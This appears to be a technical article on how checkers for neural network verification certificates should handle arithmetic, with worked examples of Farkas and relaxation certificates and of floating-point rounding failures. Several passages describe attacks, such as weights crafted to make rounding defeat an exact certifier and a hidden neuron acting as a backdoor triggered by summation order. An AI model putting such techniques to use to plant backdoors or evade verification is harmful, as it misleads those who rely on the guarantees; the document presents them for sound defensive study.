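# Exact rational or outward-rounded interval arithmetic in checkers for neural network verification certificates

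## What a certificate checker computes and why its arithmetic matters

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in some region. For an image classifier, a typical property is that the label stays the same if an attacker changes each pixel of a given picture by at most some small amount. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It reads the network, the input region and the property, and searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the property fails. The names of its two answers come from logic. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds.

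A SAT result is easy to confirm because the verifier prints a counterexample that anyone can run through the network. An UNSAT result is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and it usually comes with no evidence. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) points out that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, in which bugs are inevitable. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers also use floating point, the fast but slightly inexact arithmetic built into processors, and that rounding errors could lead them to a wrong UNSAT result.

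VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that runs neural network verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. The counts range from 1 for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, to 955 for an unfinished prototype. The counts probably omit some wrong UNSAT answers, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems beforehand. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported counterexample if it holds up, and UNSAT otherwise. A wrong UNSAT answer therefore earns full points unless another tool refutes it. The organisers name proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

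Such a proof, written out as data, is a certificate. A separate program, the checker, reads the network, the property and the certificate, and accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker works correctly, it doesn't matter how the verifier reached its answer. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues say a checker should be much simpler than the verifier and should come with strong guarantees, ideally a formal proof, that its code is correct. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to be reliable: the checker's own code, the libraries it calls, the compiler and the hardware. It excludes the verifier, which is the main reason to use a separate checker.

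### Two kinds of certificate on one small network

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- z1 = 1.5x − 0.5 and z2 = 1.5x + 0.5
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 − h2

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a very common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As x runs over its range, z1 covers −2 to 1 and z2 covers −1 to 2, so each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. Since z1 is always exactly 1 less than z2, h1 never exceeds h2 and y never rises above 0. A person can see this at a glance here, but not in a network with thousands of neurons, where a verifier has to proceed mechanically.

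One mechanical way is to split cases. Suppose the property is y < 0.1, so that a counterexample needs y ≥ 0.1, and consider first the inputs for which the first neuron is off. Any counterexample among them satisfies four inequalities:

- y − h1 + h2 ≤ 0
- h1 ≤ 0
- −h2 ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −0.1

Adding these constraints cancels everything on the left and leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.1, so there is no counterexample in this case. When the first neuron is on, h1 equals z1 and h2 is at least z2, and a similar sum gives 0 ≤ −1.1. The certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves, and each leaf lists the multipliers (here all 1) to apply to its constraints before adding them. Such a list is called a Farkas vector, after the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution.

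Checking a leaf takes little computation. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes the check as three tests: no multiplier is negative, each variable's coefficients sum to exactly zero, and the right-hand sides sum to a negative number. The checker must also confirm that every split covers both states of its neuron. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, introduced certificates of this kind for the Marabou verifier and observe that the check needs no division. The certificates can be large, however, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

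The other common kind of certificate avoids splitting, at least at first. It replaces each ReLU with a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the function over its input range, and carries these lines through the network to bound the output. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, from which α,β-CROWN descends.

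In the example, y = h1 − h2 is large when h1 is large and h2 is small, so an upper bound on y needs a line above h1 and a line below h2. The line above h1 runs through the two end points of the ReLU graph over the range of z1, which are (−2, 0) and (1, 1):

h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/3

For z1 between −2 and 0, the neuron outputs 0, and the line is at or above 0. For z1 between 0 and 1, the neuron outputs z1, and the line exceeds it by 2(1 − z1)/3, which is never negative. So the line is valid over the whole range. It is also the lowest valid line, because any valid line must pass on or above the same two end points. Gokavarapu proves the general version for a range from l < 0 to u > 0, where the line has slope u/(u − l).

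The line below h2 has a free parameter:

h2 ≥ a·z2, for any a from 0 to 1

If z2 is positive, h2 equals z2, and a·z2 is no larger than z2 because a is at most 1. If z2 is negative, h2 is 0 and a·z2 is at most 0. Because every a in the range gives a valid line, the verifier can search for the one that gives the best final bound and write it into the certificate. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser outside the checker that picks the slopes by gradient ascent, and a checker that does not depend on how they were picked.

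Putting the two lines together and writing everything in terms of x gives

y ≤ (0.5 − 1.5a)x + 0.5 − 0.5a

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it is largest at one end of the input range, and the checker only has to evaluate both ends and compare the larger value with the threshold in the property. The best choice is a = 1/3, for which x drops out and the bound is y ≤ 1/3. A smaller a gives a bound of 1 − 2a and a larger a gives a bound of a, both larger than 1/3. The true maximum of y is 0, so the best bound from the relaxation is 1/3 too high.

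When that is too much, the verifier cuts the input region into smaller pieces, where the lines fit more tightly, and bounds each piece separately. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Certificates in practice therefore mix the two ideas. Under the finer, four-type classification in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), α,β-CROWN combines two types by computing a relaxation bound at each node of a splitting search.

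For a larger network, the checker repeats the same small steps neuron by neuron. In George and colleagues' scheme for interval bounds, it recomputes each node's range from the ranges of the nodes that feed it and compares the result with the range in the certificate. The certificate's range may be looser than the recomputed one but not tighter. These steps require only school algebra, but the checker must be able to do that algebra correctly.

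### How computers hold numbers

A floating-point number is an integer of limited length multiplied by a power of a base, which in practice is two. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. When the exact result of an operation needs more digits than that, the processor normally returns the nearest number it can represent. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates the consequences with simple sums. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs 25 digits and the rounding drops the 1. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1, but makes the same error when 2^53 replaces 2^24. Reordering that sum as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, so the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms.

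Every finite binary floating-point number is a dyadic number, an integer divided by a power of two. The weights 1.5 and 0.5, for example, are 3/2 and 1/2. A checker can therefore read the weights in a network file without error. Sums, differences and products of dyadic numbers are also dyadic, although they may need more digits than the processor keeps, but quotients usually are not. No binary floating-point number, at any precision, equals the slope 1/3 in the example. The decimal 0.333 has no exact binary representation either, because it equals 333/1000 and its denominator has a factor of 5.

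A program can also store a number as a fraction or as an interval. A fraction is stored as a pair of integers, numerator and denominator, which can grow as long as necessary. An interval is stored as a lower and an upper end, with the exact value between them. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334.

### What ordinary rounding does to the check

Arithmetic with three decimal digits is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose the verifier rounds the best slope and writes a = 0.333 in the certificate. The certificate is valid because 0.333 lies between 0 and 1. The checker rounds every result to the nearest three-digit value, with ties rounded away from zero. To get the upper line, it computes the slope 1/3 as 0.333 and then the intercept as 0.333 times 2.

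| Step | Exact | Three digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the line above h1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Its intercept | 2/3 | 0.666 |
| Upper bound on h1, in terms of x | 0.5x + 0.5 | 0.500x + 0.499 |
| Lower bound on h2, in terms of x | 0.4995x + 0.1665 | 0.500x + 0.167 |
| Upper bound on y, in terms of x | 0.0005x + 0.3335 | 0.332 |
| Largest value for x from −1 to 1 | 0.334 | 0.332 |

The checker reports y ≤ 0.332, but the certificate supports only y ≤ 0.334. No choice of a would support 0.332, since the best possible bound of this form is 1/3. The two lines contribute equally to the 0.002 error, because at x = 1 the upper line is 0.001 too low and the lower line is 0.001 too high. The upper line is no longer an upper bound, since it gives 0.999 at x = 1, where h1 is exactly 1.

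A programmer might object that the intercept should have been 2 divided by 3, which rounds to 0.667, or that processors by default settle a tie by choosing the neighbour whose last digit is even. Both are reasonable ways to write the program. Here is the reported bound on y for each combination:

| | Ties away from zero | Ties to even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept computed as 0.333 × 2 | 0.332 | 0.334 |
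| Intercept computed as 2 ÷ 3 | 0.333 | 0.335 |

A reviewer could easily mistake the four programs for the same program, but each gives a different answer. Only one is correct, and its code does not show why.

If the property is y ≤ 0.333, both programs in the left-hand column accept it, although the certificate does not establish it. This is a false acceptance, the failure that makes a checker unsound. The property happens to be true of this network, where y never exceeds 0. When bounding h1 alone, however, the top left program accepts h1 ≤ 0.999, which is false at x = 1. For the property y ≤ 0.334, the program at the bottom right reports 0.335 and rejects, although the certificate is valid in exact arithmetic. This false rejection wastes the verifier's work and may send an engineer looking for a fault that does not exist, but it never lets an unproved property through.

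Checking Farkas vectors can also produce both failures. The test that the coefficients cancel exactly is fragile in floating point. If the coefficients of some variable are 2^24, 1, −2^24 and −1, their sum is zero, but adding them from left to right in single precision gives −1, and the checker rejects. The usual repair is a tolerance that treats anything sufficiently close to zero as zero. This prevents many false rejections but allows false acceptances, because a small leftover coefficient multiplied by a variable with a wide range can give a large result. VNN-COMP had a similar problem with SAT answers. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to violate the specification slightly, and as Ladner and colleagues explain, two contradictory answers to one problem could then both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped letting such counterexamples overrule an UNSAT answer.

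In a 2022 evaluation on networks for airborne collision avoidance, Isac and colleagues checked over 1.46 million leaves, and 77 failed. A separate solver with more reliable arithmetic confirmed that all 77 were free of counterexamples, so Marabou's answers were right and only the evidence was faulty. These rejections were not all false in the strict sense, since a checker should reject a vector that is wrong in exact arithmetic. But a tree's certificate is complete only if every leaf passes, and the 77 failures left 16 of the 113 UNSAT answers without a complete certificate.

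Real checkers keep about sixteen decimal digits instead of three, so the errors are far smaller but can still matter. A single neuron in a large network may sum thousands of products, and where large terms cancel, a tiny relative error becomes a large one, as the sum with 2^53 shows. An attacker can also exploit these errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims (rounding inside the network itself also plays a part here), and built networks whose weights induce wrong results in another verifier. More fundamentally, a proof cannot rest on a result that is "probably accurate to fifteen digits." To conclude y ≤ 0.333 from a rounded calculation, someone has to prove a bound on the rounding error, and an auditor must then trust that proof too.

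Some existing checkers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Marabou's own checker, a C++ program, is one of them, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Even a checker written in a rigorous language can use arithmetic that isn't rigorous. George and colleagues built theirs inside Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks mathematical proofs, but ran the VNN-COMP-style problems in ordinary double precision because they wanted to demonstrate the interface. Lean's core cannot reason about these built-in floating-point numbers without further assumptions.

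### Two remedies

Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding. The checker stores every number as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are integers of unlimited size, so adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two fractions (other than by zero) gives another exact fraction. The example comes to 167/500, or 0.334, whatever order the program does the steps in. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this method so that acceptance no longer depends on the numerical tolerances of the solver that produced the certificate. The integers can become long, however, which can slow the checker.

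Outward-rounded interval arithmetic uses the processor's fast floating-point numbers but controls the direction of rounding. The checker rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. The upper end of the final interval is therefore a valid upper bound. It may be slightly higher than the exact bound, which causes some false rejections, but a correct implementation produces no false acceptances. George and colleagues have proved such enclosure results in Lean for intervals over an explicit model of single-precision arithmetic.

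Both remedies are sound in principle, but each adds to the trusted computing base. Exact fractions usually require a library for long integers, which can be large and heavily optimised. Intervals depend on the rounding mode, the processor setting that controls which way results are rounded, and on the compiler not changing the order of operations or their rounding direction. Anyone who builds or audits a checker has to decide which remedy leaves less to trust.

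## Deciding which network the certificate is about

Exact fractions and outward-rounded intervals both control rounding inside the checker, but the network also rounds when it runs. A correct checker can therefore accept a certificate whose claim is true for the stored weights in exact arithmetic but false for the program that uses them. Before choosing an arithmetic, the designer has to decide which of two functions an accepted certificate covers. The real-valued network is the function the stored weights define when every operation is exact. The deployed network is the function a given program computes in floating point on given hardware.

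The exact and floating-point networks can differ even in a single activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two single-precision inputs for which it does, with a result of 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at about 15.0000029. The larger input is 3 × 2^-20 above 15, so the denominator should be 3 × 2^-20 above 16. But single-precision numbers just above 16 are 2 × 2^-20 apart, so the exact denominator lies halfway between two of them and rounds up to 4 × 2^-20 above 16. This makes the denominator too large, and the quotient drops. A checker using exact fractions would correctly accept a proof that SoftSign never falls, but the deployed function would still violate that property.

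*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's computation. Exact arithmetic in the checker removes the certifier's rounding but not the network's.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the language in which VNN-COMP writes its properties, has no way to state a number type, so a property file cannot specify whether it is about the real-valued network or the floating-point one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds number types. A query now declares its inputs and outputs either with a machine type such as float32 (single precision) or with the type "real". A user who chooses "real" explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a real-valued function, and acknowledges that the answer may not hold for the running program. The meaning of a float32 query is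 harder to define precisely, because ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no formal semantics. A working group set out in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but had announced no release date by 2026.

### Refuting certificates from an exact checker

The history starts with Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that relies on a floating-point optimiser. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as robust, took the most dangerous nearby image, and added random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to try to flip the network's answer. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of the same network, and refuted the robustness claim in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82.

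MIPVerify rounds too, so these results don't show whether the verifier's rounding or the network's was responsible. Murray removed the ambiguity by attacking a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. The certifier uses simpler evidence than Farkas vectors or relaxations. From the weights, it computes a constant L that limits how fast the gap between the top class's score and another class's score can change as the input moves. If the gap at an input exceeds L × ε for every other class, no input within distance ε can change the answer. L is usually an overestimate, so the resulting safety margin might be expected to cover the network's rounding.

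For each of three normally trained float32 networks, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that refute a certificate, and confirmed each pair in exact arithmetic. The distances ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 that users of these networks care about. They depended on the precision of the format, rising to between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3 when the networks ran in half precision (float16) and falling to 5 × 10^-15 or less in double precision. A search over ordinary 8-bit test images found no counterexample on these networks at the standard distances. This is encouraging, but the search is incomplete, so it doesn't prove that none exist.

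Murray then assumed an attacker who controls the weights. In a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, he added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and an output bias to cancel it. In exact arithmetic the scores barely change, and L does not depend on biases. In float32, however, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so a neuron value of 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million returns 0.3125. The output layer also multiplies 128 of these large values by weights and sums the products, which adds rounding errors proportional to their size. The output bias cancels the large values but not the errors, which Murray puts at about a million times the original ones.

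The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the exact certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 images at distance 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another 8-bit image within that distance that the float32 network classifies differently. The same method refuted 204 certificates on a network for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The true numbers of false certificates may be higher.

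Whether a real-valued claim is good enough therefore depends partly on where the weights come from. A team has some reason to expect small rounding errors in a network it trained itself, but not in one it accepts from outside. The certificate doesn't establish that the errors are small in either case. Verifying a slightly larger input region than necessary doesn't solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no fixed margin in input distance is safe for every network.

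### Why intervals can miss the deployed result

*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic covers the deployed network if the checker uses the network's number format and performs the same additions in the same order. If the order differs, the interval can miss the network's result, even though interval arithmetic allows for rounding at every step.

The counterexample adds 1, 1 and 2^24 (16,777,216) in single precision. If the checker computes (1 + 1) + 2^24, every step is exact, so both ends of its interval are 16,777,218. If the network starts with 2^24 instead, rounding drops each 1 in turn, and the network returns 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. Exact rational arithmetic also gives 16,777,218, so it misses the network's output too.

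Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO* that GPU libraries reorder sums and that even repeated runs on one GPU can give slightly different outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks with a hidden neuron that detects the order of addition and makes the network give wrong answers for some orders. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in seven of eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size, and 0.11% in the eighth. Six of the ten verifier set-ups tested missed this backdoor. All ten missed a harder version that reacts to fewer orders, although none of the eight combinations triggered it.

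A checker can't pick one order of addition and assume it is the worst case. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the smallest total. With 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2^24 + 6, whereas adding the small numbers first gives 2^24 + 4. The paper conjectures that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Adding the network's rounding to the check

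A bound on the error of the whole sum makes the search for an order unnecessary. Each neuron computes a dot product, w1·z1 + … + wn·zn, from its weights and the previous layer's values. When a processor rounds to the nearest number, each operation changes the exact result by a factor between 1 − r and 1 + r, where r is 2^-24 for float32. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order, so it picks up at most n such factors. Murray uses the resulting bound, a standard one in numerical analysis:

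|computed − exact| ≤ γ·(|w1·z1| + … + |wn·zn|) + (1 + γ)·n·t, with γ = (1 + r)^n − 1

The last part covers products too close to zero to be stored at normal precision. For float32, t is 2^-150, so this part is almost always negligible. A neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, has γ ≈ 0.000047. If the absolute values of its products add up to 100, its computed value is within 0.0047 of the exact one.

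For the sum of 1, 1 and 2^24, the bound is just over 3, so widening the checker's answer of 16,777,218 by that amount gives an interval that contains the network's answer of 16,777,216. In the MNIST network, the large bias greatly increases the possible error. With 128 inputs, γ is about 7.6 × 10^-6, so the possible error is about 7.6 millionths of the total absolute weight if the inputs are near 1, but about 7.6 times that weight if they are near one million.

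An exact checker adds this term as a fraction, and an interval checker rounds it up. If nr is below 1, either checker can replace γ with the slightly larger fraction nr/(1 − nr), which is much shorter to write out. A neuron's bias counts as one more product, the bias times 1.

In a Farkas certificate, the equation for each neuron becomes a pair of inequalities with the error term as slack. For the small network from the previous section and the property y < 0.1, the contradiction in the case where the first neuron is off was 0 ≤ −0.1. The float32 error in computing y = h1 − h2 is at most about 4 × 10^-7, so the sum becomes 0 ≤ −0.1 + 4 × 10^-7, which is still impossible. In the other case, the errors of all three computations add up to less than 10^-6, which is too small to close the gap of 1.1. The certificate therefore remains valid with the same multipliers.

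The property y ≤ 0 has no margin to absorb the error term. It holds for the real-valued network, and also for the deployed one, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so h1 never exceeds h2. But the error term turns the contradiction 0 < 0 into the true statement 0 < 0.0000004, so the checker rejects the certificate.

For a relaxation certificate, the checker widens each neuron's range by the error term before drawing the bounding lines. It also adds the error term times the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient whenever it substitutes the neuron's formula into the bound.

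The error formula assumes that nothing overflows. A float32 result beyond about 3.4 × 10^38 becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special value, "not a number", for which no bound makes sense. The checker therefore confirms for every neuron that

(1 + γ)·(|w1·z1| + … + |wn·zn|) + (1 + γ)·n·t + |bias|

stays below the largest finite number. It must use the largest values the deployed network can reach, including the errors from earlier layers. Murray accordingly works through the network one layer at a time, first ruling out overflow in a layer and then bounding its rounding error, which feeds the overflow check for the next layer.

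Murray tested the cost of such terms by building them into a certifier of the same kind as the one he attacked. It rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted. The percentage of test images that it accepted fell as follows:

| Network | Real-valued claim | Float32 claim | Float32 claim with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
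| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision on the given input and replaced some worst-case estimates with measured values. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large mainly because rounding errors grow with the inputs, which are large relative to the distance being tested. A network of the same shape for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. At half precision, the certifier accepted nothing. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for the network's rounding, lost far more on most of the networks.

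A checker needs the worst-case term, even though it is pessimistic, because a certificate has to hold for every input in a region and perhaps against an attacker who chose the weights. For transformers, the networks behind language models, Yao and colleagues measured differences between GPUs that were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. They also give a statistical bound for sums, which grows with the square root of the number of values added and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. These smaller values are enough for their purpose, which is to detect a cloud provider that runs the wrong model.

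Even that term covers only some deployments. It applies to direct dot products computed in any order, but not to Winograd convolution, which computes different intermediate values. It also holds only if the activation function adds no rounding error, which is true of ReLU but not of smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Some programs replace extremely small results with zero to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32, and showed that increasing the constant for each operation from 2^-150 to 2^-126 accounts for this. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results apply to, and a checker's acceptance message is a natural place to do so.

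One alternative is to verify the deployed program itself, bit for bit. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. Another alternative is to change the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, the program can remove all numerical error by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value. The real-valued and deployed networks then agree, but the designer has to train the network with this restriction.

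### Reading weights, inputs and thresholds

Whichever network the claim concerns, the checker must start from the stored dyadic values of the weights, because the network uses those values. For example, a weight that a programmer set to 0.1 is stored as 13,421,773/2^27, which is about 1.5 × 10^-9 more than one tenth.

Decimals in the property file need the opposite treatment. In a "real" query, the threshold 0.1 means exactly 1/10. If a parser rounds it to float32 before it reaches the checker, the checker tests y ≤ 0.1000000015 instead. It would then wrongly accept a bound of 0.100000001, even if every later step is exact. Rounding can also shrink the input region. The float32 number nearest to 0.7 is about 0.699999988, so a parser that rounds the condition x ≤ 0.7 drops the real inputs between that number and 0.7.

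An exact checker avoids both errors by reading the decimal text directly as a fraction. An interval checker can enclose each decimal between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. It then uses the one that makes the input region larger if the decimal is an input bound, or the one that makes the threshold stricter if it is a threshold.

The same text may mean something else in a float32 query. Roy and colleagues require both sides of a comparison to have the same type, so a constant compared with a float32 output must be a float32 value. They leave the constant's exact meaning to the definition of the model format. ONNX has no formal definition yet, so the checker's documentation has to specify whether 0.1 means one tenth or the nearest float32 number.

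Inputs often go through a conversion as well. Image programs usually divide pixel intensities from 0 to 255 by 255. An intensity of 51 should become 1/5, but float32 cannot represent 1/5, so the deployed network receives a rounded value. Murray states the guarantee for every representable input in the region. The region must therefore be wide enough to include the rounded pixels, or the claim must cover the division too.

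Finally, the checker should read the original network file, not a version the verifier has simplified. When every neuron in a layer is always on, verifiers often merge that layer with the next by multiplying the two weight matrices. Jia and Rinard used the rounding differences this causes to mislead CROWN. An exact checker can safely redo the merge in fractions for a claim about the real-valued network, but for a claim about the deployed network it has to keep the layers separate, because the deployed network rounds between them.

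## Checking a certificate in exact rational arithmetic

Once the claim is fixed and the original network file is available, an exact checker has little mathematics to do. It reads every number as a fraction, tests each linear relaxation at a few points, multiplies the constraints by the certificate's multipliers and adds them up, and compares the total with the property.

### A relaxation certificate, step by step

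The small network with y = h1 − h2 is a good test because the 1/3 in its best bound, y ≤ 1/3, has no exact finite binary or decimal form. Suppose the property is exactly y ≤ 1/3. The certificate contains the range of each neuron, the two lines for a = 1/3, and a list of multipliers.

The checker reads the certificate's numbers exactly as written, as it does the weights, so it treats a slope of 0.333 as 333/1000, not as an approximation of 1/3. It accepts any slope or multiplier that passes the tests below.

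Next, the checker confirms that the ranges in the certificate contain the true ones, −2 to 1 for z1 and −1 to 2 for z2.

The line above h1 is (1/3)z1 + 2/3. The graph of ReLU is convex, meaning that it only ever bends upwards, so a line that is on or above it at both ends of a range is on or above it everywhere in between. The checker therefore needs two tests:

- at z1 = −2 the line gives −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and ReLU gives 0
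- at z1 = 1 the line gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and ReLU gives 1

Both inequalities hold with equality, so even a small rounding error can make either one fail. With three decimal digits, the same line came to 0.999 at the upper end and failed.

A proposed lower line can lie below the graph at both end points and still rise above it at the bend, so in general the checker must also test the point 0. The lower line for h2, (1/3)z2, passes through the bend, so the checker only needs to test the end points, where −1/3 is at most 0 and 2/3 is at most 2.

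The checker then multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. An equation such as z1 = (3/2)x − 1/2 counts as two inequalities, one in each direction, and the certificate can use either one.

| Constraint | Multiplier | Contribution to the right-hand side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y − h1 + h2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 − (1/3)z1 ≤ 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (1/3)z2 − h2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z1 − (3/2)x ≤ −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
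| (3/2)x − z2 ≤ −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

Everything on the left except y cancels. The right-hand sides add up to 1/3, so the total is y ≤ 1/3 and the checker accepts.

Gokavarapu calls such a list of multipliers an entailment certificate. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the combined left-hand side exactly equals the property's, and that the combined right-hand side is no larger than the property's threshold. A Farkas vector has to produce a contradiction, which is difficult for a tight property because the counterexample condition is a strict inequality. A counterexample to y ≤ 1/3 needs y > 1/3, which a system with only ≤ constraints cannot express. In Gokavarapu's worked example, the sum of two neurons is at most 1/2. The entailment certificate proves this bound exactly, but the Farkas vector only rules out sums of 7/12 or more. A checker for tight properties therefore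 needs either entailment certificates or a way to track strict inequalities.

Exact arithmetic also can't repair a certificate that the verifier has already rounded. The double-precision number nearest to 1/3 is about 1.9 × 10^-17 too small. With that value as the slope a, the best provable bound is about 3.7 × 10^-17 above 1/3, so an exact checker rejects y ≤ 1/3. The rejection is correct because the certificate doesn't prove the claim. Either the verifier has to export the slope as a fraction, or the user has to loosen the bound in the property slightly.

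### Doing without division

None of these steps divides one number by another. The 1/3 in the certificate is just a pair of integers, and the checker combines such pairs by the usual rules:

- a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd)
- (a/b)·(c/d) = (ac)/(bd)
- a/b ≤ c/d exactly when ad ≤ cb, provided b and d are positive

Exact rational arithmetic only requires adding, multiplying and comparing integers. Adding 1/3 and 1/6 gives 9/18, and to compare 9/18 with 1/2, the checker compares 9 × 2 with 1 × 18. Most libraries would also reduce 9/18 to 1/2. This uses integer division, but it only keeps the numbers short and cannot change the answer.

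The one place where division seems necessary is the slope u/(u − l) of the line above a ReLU. The checker can take the slope from the certificate and test the line at its end points, as above. It can also multiply the whole inequality by u − l, which is positive:

(u − l)·h ≤ u·(z − l)

For h1 this reads 3·h1 ≤ z1 + 2.

Isac and colleagues used floating point in their 2022 checker and valued the absence of division because it makes rounding errors less troublesome. An exact checker has no rounding errors, but avoiding division still leaves fewer operations to prove correct and rules out division by zero. Without division, dyadic inputs also produce only dyadic intermediate results, so the checker doesn't need general fractions.

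### A Farkas leaf in Marabou's format

Marabou writes its certificates in a slightly different form. Each neuron has a variable b for its input and a variable f for its output. A fixed table of equations links the variables, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. Isac and colleagues illustrate the format with a chain of two neurons:

- b1 = x1 − x2 and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1 and f2 = ReLU(b2)
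- y = f2

The inputs are x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1, and a counterexample must have y between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves. If the first neuron is off, b1 is at most 0, but x1 − x2 is at least 1. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, f2 is 0, which directly contradicts y ≥ 0.25, so the leaf only has to contain the variable f2.

The remaining leaf, with both neurons on, needs a real Farkas vector. Its five equations, each written with zero on the right, are:

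| Equation | Multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | −2 |
| −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | 1 |
| f2 − y = 0 | 0 |
| b1 − f1 = 0 | −2 |
| b2 − f2 = 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0, so b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. Since x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at most 1, b2 is at most −2. But the second neuron is on, which requires b2 to be at least 0, so the leaf contains no counterexample. The checker reaches this conclusion by computing an upper bound on the left side of the weighted sum. It replaces each variable with a positive coefficient by its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient by its lower bound, which gives −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The left side is therefore at most −2 and cannot equal 0.

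The multipliers may be negative here because they apply to equations. More usefully, the coefficients don't have to cancel. Suppose rounding in the verifier had turned the first −2 into −1.99. The sum would be −1.99·x1 + 1.99·x2 − 0.01·b1 − b2, with a leftover term in b1. Since b1 is at least 0 in this leaf, the largest possible value is −3.98 + 1.99 = −1.99, and the proof still works. This is a sound replacement for a tolerance, because the checker multiplies each leftover coefficient by the worst value of its variable and adds the result to the total. In exact arithmetic, any vector that produces a negative total is a valid proof, however much rounding went into finding it. The method needs finite bounds on every variable with a leftover coefficient.

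To check the whole tree, the checker first confirms that the root matches the original query. It then walks down the branches, checking each split against the ReLUs in the query and updating the bounds. Later versions of the format add a third variable to each neuron, aux = f − b, which is never negative. Turning a neuron off then means setting the upper bounds of b and f to 0, and turning it on means setting the lower bound of b and the upper bound of aux to 0. No split adds an equation, so the entire tree uses one table.

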